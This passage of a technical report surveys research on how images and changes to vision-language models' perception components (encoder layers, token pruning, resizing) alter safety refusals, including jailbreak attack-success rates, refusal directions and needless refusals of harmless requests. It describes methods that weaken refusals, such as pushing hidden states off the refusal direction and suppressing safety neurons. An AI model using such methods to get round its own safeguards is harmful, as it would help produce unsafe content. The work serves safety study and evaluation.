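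Real moderation services have made changes of this kind. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced a model whose scores reflect the probability of a violation more accurately than its predecessor's. In its current moderation guide, OpenAI says that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

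Label names can change as well as scores. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* describes how Amazon's cloud division replaced a model that labels images and video. The top-level labels "Drugs" and "Tobacco" became "Drugs & Tobacco", and "Explosions and Blasts" moved from "Visually Disturbing" to "Violence". A filter that matched only "Drugs" would have stopped finding anything. AWS told video customers to review the new labels and scores, and said it would move their accounts to the new model automatically from 13 May 2024 unless they asked for an extension.

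### What pinning a model version covers

A customer who uses a model through an API can usually pin it by naming a fixed version in each request. Pinning keeps the weights from changing, but it is less clear whether it also keeps image preprocessing, such as resizing, the same.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will not change. It excludes surrounding infrastructure, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that updates there occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It lists image resizing in neither group. The company's image guide sets size limits by model, which suggests, but does not guarantee, that the limits normally stay the same for a given ID. Anthropic does make visible changes under existing IDs. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 November 2026 announce that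 text from three models already on sale now carries a watermark.

OpenAI's guide also lists its image rules by model. Most entries give only the model's general name, but the entry for GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, gives the rate for converting image patches into billed tokens for a specific dated version.

Some customers have reported changes even though the model's name stayed the same. In the forum thread *Gpt-5.4-mini*, from May 2026, a user posted two responses from the same dated version to the same script and screenshot. The input token count was 65,599 for the first response and 2,358 for the second, about a day later. The model described the screenshot correctly both times, so the fault may have been only in the counting. In another thread, *Downscaling degradation issue started happening today with NB2*, a user of a Google image-editing model reported that large uploads had started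 to lose quality from one day to the next. Another user got cleaner results from the same model through a different Google service. These user reports are unconfirmed, and the Google model was a preview version, which customers might expect to be less stable.

When a customer moves from a pinned model to a newer one, the image rules can change even if the customer's own code stays the same. In OpenAI's service, a request that sets no detail level gets "auto". On GPT-5.4, "auto" means "high", which allows at most 2,500 patches, so the service shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to roughly 1,830 by 1,370. On GPT-6 Astra, "auto" means "original", so the same photograph keeps its full size and covers 11,750 patches. A photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, which GPT-5.4 would shrink, covers 47,000 patches on GPT-6 Astra, and the service rejects the request because the limit is 30,000.

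Code that uses coordinates can also break when the model changes. Older Claude models shrink a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,456 by 819 and report positions in the smaller picture. A program written for them multiplies each position by about 1.32 to convert it to the original size. Newer models keep this picture at full size, so the same program would locate a warning label at pixel 1,319 when it is really at pixel 1,000. Anthropic tells developers to check which size limits apply to their model before they convert coordinates.

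Even advice about image settings goes out of date. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor programming habits, recommends cropping and shrinking screenshots and requesting low detail to save money, and gives an example using GPT-4.1 mini. According to OpenAI's current guide, "low" and "high" have the same size limits on that model, so only cropping and shrinking would save money. The catalogue warns that these controls differ between providers and may change.

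### Research on silent changes

Researchers have measured how often hosted language models change without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider serves a particular model, from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token of output along with its log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. They then compared each 24-hour window with the one before it:

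S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two windows, and n is the number of tokens. Because these averages fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none. Four endpoints at Microsoft's Azure had two, including one that served OpenAI's GPT-4o. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, where a customer might expect more stability. The researchers could not confirm what had happened. Of the four providers they are known to have contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

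Parikh tested whether endpoints serve the advertised model. Models have characteristic answers to requests such as "Name a smell", and Parikh correctly identified which of 94 models was answering in 92.5% of trials, using 40 one-word answers. Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick served Gemma 4, so anyone who sent it pictures would have been using a different perception component from Maverick's.

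A difference between two endpoints does not prove bad faith. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also serve the same model with different sampling settings and default instructions. Parikh found 18 endpoints whose answers differed from other providers' but still matched the advertised model.

This research overlooks perception updates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation, changed system prompts and further reinforcement learning as changes that a deployed model may undergo, none of them specific to perception. A test that sends only the letter "x" or asks for a smell cannot detect a new rule for resizing photographs.

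Customers could test for changes in how a provider processes images by sending the same large photograph of small print every day, recording how many input tokens the provider bills, and checking what the model can read. Parikh already uses billed tokens to find hidden instructions, and the forum user noticed the change in GPT-5.4 mini in the same way. At the prices in Anthropic's image guide, sending one 3,840 by 2,160 picture a day to Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about seven dollars a year, plus the cost of the answers. The token count would reveal a change in resizing but not a new encoder that produces the same number of tokens, so the reading check is needed too.

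### Safeguards and their costs

A company can keep the old version available, like the frozen signal mentioned earlier, for systems that are not ready to switch. It then has to maintain that version and accept the old encoder's faults for longer, including any hazards it fails to detect. If the company rents the model, the provider decides when to retire the old version. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers two months to test a replacement.

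Access restrictions prevent new undeclared consumers, but somebody has to review requests while other teams wait. If the wait is long, a team may copy the output from a system that already has access, and the owner again loses track of who uses it. Restrictions also can't prevent undeclared use of an encoder whose weights the company has published.

A dependency register records who uses each output. Sculley and colleagues describe a tool at Google that lets engineers annotate data sources and automatically checks that every dependency is annotated, which makes it safer to replace or delete a source. A register is useful only if it is part of the release process and engineers keep it current. It covers only data that passes through the tool, so it would miss a private script that reads an old log.

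The company can also attach a version label to every score, vector and transcript. Sculley and colleagues argue that a prediction should include information about the model that produced it and how other systems should use it. The marketplace's filter could then stop and raise an alarm when it receives output from a version that has no cut-off. Uploads would have to wait until somebody set one, but the 350 harmful images would not get through unnoticed.

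## Why attaching an image changes what a model refuses

Developers mainly use text to train language models to refuse harmful requests. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that harmful requests with images are harder to collect for training. Many multimodal models therefore depend on the refusals their language component learned from text, which may not carry over when visual tokens are present.

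A language model computes a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers, for every input token at each layer. The first word of the answer depends on the hidden state at the last input token, so whether the model refuses depends largely on that state. In text models, researchers can find a direction in the space of hidden states that strongly influences refusal. They take the average hidden state for requests the model refuses and subtract the average for requests it answers. Pushing a hidden state along this direction makes a refusal more likely. An image adds tens to thousands of visual tokens, which the model uses to compute the hidden state at the last input token, so the image can move that state even if the wording of the request stays the same. Researchers agree that this happens but give different accounts of why it changes refusals.

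### The representation-shift account

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested three open models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious queries, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the queries with the original pictures, 56.87% with a blank image and 57.21% with pictures covered in random noise, so what the picture showed evidently made little difference. The figure was 1.91% with text alone and 5.52% with a caption instead of the picture.

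Liu and colleagues suggest that developers train the vision and language parts separately, so inputs with images produce hidden states in a different region from text, and refusals learned in the text region do not transfer to the new one. A two-dimensional plot of the hidden states supports the first half of this, as inputs with and without images formed separate clusters. They describe the hidden state h for a request x with an image as

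h(x, img) = h*(x, img) + α [h(x, img′) − h(x)]

Here h* is the state an ideal model would have, img′ is a meaningless image, h(x) is the state for text alone, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shift. The term in brackets measures the effect of having any image at all. When the researchers subtracted this shift from LLaVA's hidden states, the unsafe rate with the original pictures fell from 61.53% to 3.15%. The model's score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 68.03 to 66.14.

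The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so the improvement could mean either that the correction helped the model recognise harm or that it made the model refuse more of everything. Testing harmless requests that sound risky would have shown which.

### A shift that makes requests look safer

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, split the shift caused by attaching an image into two parts. One makes the request look safer to the model than it is, an effect they call safety perception distortion. The other carries the image's content, which the model needs to answer questions about the image.

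To separate the parts, they first found a safety direction s, the average hidden state for safe text minus the average for unsafe text. They then replaced each image with a caption and measured the difference m between the hidden state with the image and the one with the caption. The part of m that lies along s is

(m · s / ‖s‖²) s

In a simplified case with only two dimensions, suppose adding a picture shifts the model's activations by m = (3, 4), and s = (1, 0) is the direction that makes a request look safer. The part of m that makes the request look safer is then (3, 0), and the remaining (0, 4) carries the picture's content. A method called ShiftDC subtracts (3, 0) and keeps (0, 4). On MM-SafetyBench, a test of harmful requests with images, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers) from 70.5% to 43.6% for pictures that also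 contained harmful text.

Evidence for distorted perception comes from simple classifiers that label a request safe or unsafe from the model's hidden state. A classifier trained on text was right about 90% of the time on text but only about 60% of the time on inputs with images. It labelled roughly 70% of the unsafe inputs with images as safe. Training a classifier on inputs with images raised accuracy on them to only about 65%. If that result is general, images shift the hidden states of all requests towards those of safe ones and also make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

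Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They object that the evidence relies on requests whose harmful part appears only in the picture. A picture can clearly show a weapon but not fraud, so the model may fail to understand the request. When they kept the harmful wording in the text, classifiers almost perfectly separated benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

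The objection is strong, although Zou and colleagues did add a caption describing the picture to the text version. But the captioning model had also received the request, so any danger may have been clearer in the captions than in the pictures.

### A refusal mechanism that still works

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MMAligner* that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when an image is present, but harmful requests with images no longer trigger it. They compared text-only and image versions of 972 requests. Across four open models, the refusal rate for unsafe requests was an average of 31.61 percentage points lower with images. It also fell in two commercial models, from 83.02% to 57.00% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 69.03% to 46.91% for Gemini-3-Flash. Both commercial models classified at least 97% of the pairs as having the same intent, which makes it less likely that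 refusals fell because the image versions were vaguer.

For each model, the researchers then took 50 harmless inputs with images and pushed the model's hidden states along a safety direction found with text. The four open models refused 68% to 92% of these inputs. A push of the same size in the opposite direction led to refusals in at most 8% of cases, and a push at right angles in at most 18%. This is good evidence that the direction still controls refusal when an image is present.

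Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. They used text to find 48 to 130 neurons per model that drive refusal. Suppressing those neurons reduced refusals of directly harmful requests by an average of 43 points across tests that mostly included images.

The refusal direction persists when an image is added, but the point along it at which the model starts refusing may change. MMAligner found that the distance a hidden state must move before the model refuses differs between text and images, so it estimated that distance separately for each.

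### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Moving hidden states back towards refusal should help whichever account is right, so repairing a model this way does not show which one is. A better test would measure the model's internal signals for harm and for refusal separately. If images distort the model's perception, adding one should weaken the harm signal. If the safety mechanism works but is not triggered, the harm signal should stay about the same while the refusal signal drops.

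Harmless requests that sound risky can also test whether images make requests look safer. If they do, adding an image should make the model refuse fewer of these requests, and should never make it stricter. D'Incà and colleagues found signs of the opposite in Gemma 3, where the hidden states for both safe and unsafe images were shifted towards refusal. Subtracting the average state for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, separated safe images from unsafe ones much better.

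An image's effect on refusals seems to depend on the direction in which it shifts the model's hidden states, not merely on their leaving a familiar region. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested this in reverse, by subtracting either the shift or a random direction of equal size from inputs with images. At one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the shift raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting the random direction left them at 15.9%. The shift had a clearly larger effect than the random direction in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer.

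The size of that effect is less certain. Yin and colleagues first counted refusals by looking for standard phrases, which gave an average gain of 41 points. The gain shrank to 8 points when they used a language model as judge, which also counted milder refusals. They selected prompts that the models refused as text, so their experiment could show an image weakening refusal but not strengthening it.

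### Refusal threshold and sensitivity

Suppose an update raises refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 90%. If refusals of harmless requests stay at 20%, the model has become better at telling the two apart. If they rise to 34%, it is no better at telling them apart and refuses more of both.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

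d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The first number, d′, is the model's sensitivity, or how well its refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, is its refusal threshold, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily. The formulas assume that both kinds of request produce equally wide bell curves on some internal scale of apparent harm.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the two measures to text requests. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before the user's words. Changing the system prompt shifted c much more than d′, and all 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering.

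### What a blank image does

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same measures in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They sent 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones to 17 open models, first as text alone and then with a plain white image of 1,024 by 768 pixels. No request mentioned an image. They tested five of the models with reasoning on and off, giving 22 settings. A separate language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

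The blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings (the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero), making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The table shows half of the 22 settings. A positive shift means that the model refused more than with text alone. The last two columns show the shift for one fixed photograph and for neutral filler text.

| Setting | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Blank image | Photo | Filler text |
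|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | +0.76 | +0.84 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | +0.73 | +0.86 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.52 | +0.53 | −0.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.48 | +0.69 | +0.07 |
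| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 98.6% → 98.9% | 81.4% → 71.1% | −0.12 (unclear) | +0.10 | +0.63 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.29 | −0.22 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.85 | −0.66 | −0.11 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.73 |
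| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | −0.95 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off shows how the calculation works. With text alone, z(H) is 1.54 and z(F) is −0.16, after a small standard correction that keeps shares of 0% and 100% from giving infinite values. The threshold is

c = −½ (1.54 − 0.16) = −0.69

With the blank image, z(H) falls to 0.51 and z(F) to −0.83, which gives

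c = −½ (0.51 − 0.83) = +0.16

The refusal threshold rose by 0.85, so the model refused less. The study reports this as a shift of −0.85. Sensitivity also fell, from 1.70 to 1.34. The model answered about 30% of the harmful requests, up from 6%. A test with only harmless requests would have missed this and shown only the drop in needless refusals, which would have looked like an improvement.

In 14 settings, the blank image clearly changed how often models refused both harmful and harmless requests, and the two rates moved in the same direction each time. Sensitivity fell in 8 of the 22 settings, rose in 3 and showed no clear change in 11. Images therefore sometimes make models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but changes in the refusal threshold were more common and usually larger.

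The ten stricter settings are evidence against the idea that images always make requests look safer. Liu and colleagues and Zou and colleagues relied heavily on LLaVA models and looked mainly for harmful requests that models failed to refuse. The LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean result fits their findings, but LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed, a version of the same model with additional safety training on images, became stricter. The Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL-8B also moved in opposite directions. Whether a model becomes stricter or looser evidently depends on how developers train it, although Zhang, Feng and colleagues could not explain why a particular model changes in one direction or the other.

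The threshold result depends little on which language model judges the answers. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of answers, and its judgments showed a clear shift in 18 settings. The study covers only open models and English requests. A model that did not refuse a harmful request may still have given a useless answer.

### Photographs, image sizes and filler text

A photograph had much the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the shifts with the blank image had a correlation of 0.97 with the shifts for one fixed photograph, and 0.93 with those for twenty everyday photographs used in rotation. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which shifted by +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the twenty photographs, so image content can matter in some models.

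The researchers also varied the size and number of blank images in 17 settings, 15 of which had shown a clear shift in the main test. In those 15, changing the size or number never reversed the direction of the shift. Even the smallest image usually produced most of the shift.

An image also makes the input longer, which might change refusals by itself. To check this, the researchers replaced the image with neutral text of the same token length. In 11 of the 15 settings, the text moved the threshold much less than the image or in the opposite direction. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as much as the image or more. MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off is one of those four, so length alone could account for much of the shift in the worked example. With reasoning on, the text shifted the same model's threshold by only −0.19, compared with −0.99 for the image.

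### Blocking attention to the image

When a language model processes a token, it uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Zhang, Feng and colleagues blocked every token after the image from attending to the visual tokens. The image stayed in the input, so its length did not change.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
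| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

The figures are refusal rates from a separate run, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones. The block brought refusals back towards the text-only level in the first three models and in Qwen3-VL-8B. Kimi-VL's refusal rate moved the same way, but its test had only 100 requests, so the result could be due to chance. In MiMo-VL, refusals ended above the text-only level. Either the block or the later positions of the tokens after the image may have caused that, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

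In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the request. These models process tokens from left to right, so the hidden states for the words of the request were the same with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of those 19 settings. An image can therefore change refusal without changing how the model encodes the request, though the model's assessment of harm might still change at a later token. The study did not measure whether the models recognised harm, so it does not resolve the disagreement between Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues.

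The researchers also measured a refusal signal, learned from text, at the last input token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-Clean and MiMo-VL, attaching an image moved this signal in the same direction as it moved refusals. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA-Mixed, refusals changed but the signal hardly moved. MMAligner's explanation fits the first three models better than the other two, where the image may affect refusals through something other than this signal.

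In a final experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers added the average shift that the image causes in the hidden state to the last input token of 100 harmless text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65. When the same requests included the image, subtracting the shift lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Shifts of the same size in random directions had no clear effect.

### Does the text alone decide?

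Li and colleagues tested ten open vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images and text, and concluded instead that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They combined 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions, including no image and a blank image, and three kinds of wording. When the request was directly harmful, five models refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect.

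The two sets of measurements agree more closely than the conclusions do. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, adding a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 97.0% to 98.5% in Li and colleagues' tests, and from 96.9% to 98.5% in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' tests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found a large effect only on harmless requests that sound risky, where refusals rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. Li and colleagues did not test such requests. Their safe requests were ordinary instructions, which the models almost never refused as text, and they chose harmful intents that models reliably refused as text.

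The same threshold shift changes a model's refusal rate less when the rate is already near 0% or 100%. If sensitivity stays the same, a shift of +0.5 raises the rate from 2% to 6% or from 97% to 99%, but from 50% to 69%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies to requests with high text-only refusal. The conclusion is reasonable for plainly harmful or plainly harmless requests, but not for borderline ones. Even in their own data, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmful requests from 85.6% to 95.6%.

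### From adding an image to updating a component

The blank-image study compares refusals with and without an image, but it does not test replacing an encoder. When a developer updates a perception component, both versions of the system receive an image, so much of the shift in refusals caused by adding an image may be common to both. The update's effect depends on how much that shift differs between versions, and the difference could be small even in a model that reacts strongly to images.

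The tests with different image sizes come closest to a perception update, because raising a resolution limit would also give the model more visual tokens per picture. In 6 of the 15 settings with a clear shift, the largest amount of image input had a clearly different effect from the smallest. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, the shift grew from −0.74 with 254 visual tokens to −1.22 with 4,017. A blank canvas has no detail that a change in size could hide or reveal, so the difference must come from the form of the input, not its content. Experiments that change the encoder layer or prune tokens test the perception component itself.

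## What happens to safety when only the perception component changes

When a developer updates a perception component, users keep sending the same pictures and requests, and only the vectors that the language model receives change. Researchers have simulated this by taking vectors from a different encoder layer, discarding some of them, and masking or replacing the encoder. Most of these experiments leave the language model's weights unchanged, so any change in refusals must come from its input.

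### A different encoder layer

The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers. The projector usually takes vectors from the second-last layer, but it accepts them from any layer because they are all the same size. Bachu and colleagues used this to change the language model's input without changing any weights. They paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, such as a television or a city skyline, and ran the same pairs through the model using vectors from different layers.

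The paper reports requests that LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision refused with the usual layer but answered fluently and harmfully with an earlier one. For LLaVA-1.5, it gives averages over three groups of layers. The table shows the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer according to Llama Guard, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

| Harmful requests | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
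|---|---|---|---|
| Ten requests, each with ten pictures | 75.4% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Requests from the minijailbreak-V28K collection | 53.8% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| Requests from the AdvBench collection, with everyday photographs | 83.3% | 53.5% | 51.2% |

The last group includes the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses, so the table compares early layers with late ones, not with the unmodified system.

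Human raters disagreed with Llama Guard about which layers produce the most harmful answers. Three volunteers each rated 200 answers without knowing which layer had produced them. On the ten-request set, they judged 29.5% of answers harmful for the earliest layers, 55.1% for the middle ones and 66.0% for the latest, which reverses the order in the table. On the AdvBench set, the middle layers had the highest rate, at 83.3%. In one early-layer reply, the model agreed that it could do what the user asked but gave no instructions, and Llama Guard still classified the answer as unsafe, which helps to explain the disagreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of layer affects how often the model gives harmful answers, but weak evidence that the earliest layers are the most dangerous.

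Using early layers also made the model much less capable. Its average accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, was 24.8% with the earliest layers, 47.3% with the middle ones and 74.1% with the latest. A developer who tested general ability would notice a change that large. The model also refused more harmless requests that sound risky: 8.4% with the earliest layers, compared with 2.7% with the middle ones and 2.9% with the latest. By Llama Guard's count, the model gave both more harmful answers and more needless refusals with the earliest layers, which means it was less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and had not just changed its threshold for refusing. By the volunteers' count, it may simply have become worse at answering anything.

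Bachu and colleagues attribute the harmful answers to unfamiliar input. They argue that safety training covered only vectors from the usual layer, so when the model receives vectors from other layers, it still writes fluently but no longer refuses reliably. A loss of visual detail is an unlikely cause, because the pictures had little to do with the requests. Further safety training with vectors from the other layers lowered the average rate on the ten-request set from 64.6% to 38.0%. This fits the explanation, although extra safety training might help whatever the cause.

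Unfamiliar vectors are a reason to expect a model's behaviour to change, but we can't predict from them whether it will refuse more or less. A blank image is also unusual input, and it made some models refuse more and others less, so only a test can show the direction of the change.

### Discarding visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5 normally gives its language model 576 visual tokens per picture. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight ways to reduce that number in the 7-billion-parameter version. Six discard 75% of the tokens and keep those that seem most important, judging by the picture alone or by the user's words. For comparison, the paper also tests discarding 75% at random. It measures attack success on three sets of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) and usefulness on four general tests.

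| Method | Tokens removed | Attack success | Usefulness | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 | 3.39 |
| Random | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 | 3.20 |
| HiPrune (judges by picture) | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 | 2.79 |
| PruMerge (picture) | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 | 2.51 |
| FasterVLM (picture) | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 | 2.74 |
| TRIM (judges by user's words) | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 | 2.31 |
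| SparseVLM (words) | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 | 2.64 |
| FitPrune (words) | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 | 2.21 |
| LLaVA-MQT (learned queries) | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 | – |
| LLaVA-Mini (learned queries) | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 | – |

The six importance-based pruning methods raised attack success by 6 to 9 points and lowered usefulness by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Random pruning removed just as many tokens without raising attack success, so the number of tokens removed cannot explain the rise.

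Wang and colleagues explain it by how the language model divides its attention among the visual tokens. Let S be the total attention weight of the tokens that show something harmful, and N the total weight of all the other visual tokens. The harmful tokens' share of the attention is

ρ = S / (S + N)

Suppose a picture shows a weapon in front of a wall, with S = 1 for the weapon and N = 3 for the wall. Then ρ is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Importance-based pruning keeps the weapon's tokens and discards most of the wall's. If this reduces N to 0.5, ρ rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, although the weapon's tokens are unchanged. Random pruning that keeps a quarter of the tokens reduces S to about 0.25 and N to about 0.75, so ρ stays at 0.25.

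The last column of the table supports this explanation. Attention entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the visual tokens, and all six importance-based methods lowered it far more than random pruning did. Among the six, though, entropy is a poor predictor of attack success. FasterVLM had the highest attack success but the second-highest entropy. The more convincing evidence is that attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 65% to 58% when the researchers artificially evened out the attention in a system pruned with TRIM.

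Removing the foreground of the picture lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 50.0%, while removing the background raised it to 65.9%. The two scores reported for removing the background, one for attacks and one for science questions, match TRIM's to two decimal places. They may be the same measurement, in which case they add no new evidence.

Randomly pruning 75% of the tokens may have weakened the model's refusals while also making the harmful pictures harder to understand, so that the two effects cancelled out. In MM-SafetyBench the harmful content is in the picture, so a model that cannot make out the picture cannot comply with the request. Attack success was 60.1% with 50% of tokens randomly pruned, and it fell to 55.6% at 80% and 34.9% at 99%.

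The same doubt applies to LLaVA-Mini, which compresses a picture into a single token using learned queries, trained vectors that gather information from the whole picture. Attacks on it succeeded only 32.0% of the time, with no loss of usefulness. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate to attention being spread more evenly, but a single token may carry too little of the text in a picture for some jailbreaks to work. LLaVA-Mini also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in more than its token selector, because its queries have to be trained. That training may itself have changed its refusals.

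### A pruning rule that raised refusals

Pruning had the opposite effect in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The paper's pruning method raised the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests from 20.4% to 33.7% for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and from 15.5% to 24.4% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

One method tries to remove visual tokens that are thought to be unfamiliar input that disrupts the language model. At a chosen layer inside the language model, it scores each visual token by the most attention the token gets from any word in the second half of the user's text, then discards the lowest-scoring tokens. Discarding the highest-scoring tokens instead made the model less safe, and discarding tokens at random gave a result in between.

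In principle, this is close to the rules that Wang and colleagues found harmful, because TRIM, SparseVLM and FitPrune also keep the tokens most relevant to the user's words. Yet random pruning was safer than relevance-based pruning in one study and less safe in the other, so the two results cannot both hold for every model and pruning method.

Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict. Gu and colleagues often prune partway through the language model, when the words of the request have already absorbed information from the whole picture, including the background. They also chose the layer and the amount of pruning separately for each test, picking the combination that scored best on a sample. With one fixed layer for all tests, refusals still rose from 19.0% to 30.5% on SafeBench, which uses pictures of written harmful instructions. On MM-SafetyBench they rose only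 from 33.7% to 35.6%, compared with 39.5% with the tuned settings. The two studies also had no models in common, which could explain the rest of the difference.

An average refusal rate can also hide large changes on individual benchmarks. When Gu and colleagues ran FastV, an existing pruning method, on Qwen-2.5-VL, the model's average refusal rate was 22.7%, close to the 20.4% without pruning. But refusals fell from 19.0% to zero on SafeBench and rose from 8.5% to 29.8% on HADES, another set of harmful pictures and requests.

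### Masking an encoder

A developer could also save computation by removing one encoder from a model that has several. The masking experiments in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* replace an encoder's output with zeros and measure its contribution as

u = (accuracy with all encoders − accuracy without this one) / accuracy with all encoders

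If masking an encoder lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%, its u is 0.25. A negative u means the model does better without the encoder. Eagle-X5 7B has five encoders, and masking a particular set of three lowered overall performance by less than 4%. In Eagle-X4 8B Plus, a related model with four encoders, one had a u of 0.93 on tasks that involve charts and text in images, so masking it left the model almost unable to do them.

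These tests cover capability only. Whether masking an encoder changes refusals remains untested.

### Replacing the encoder

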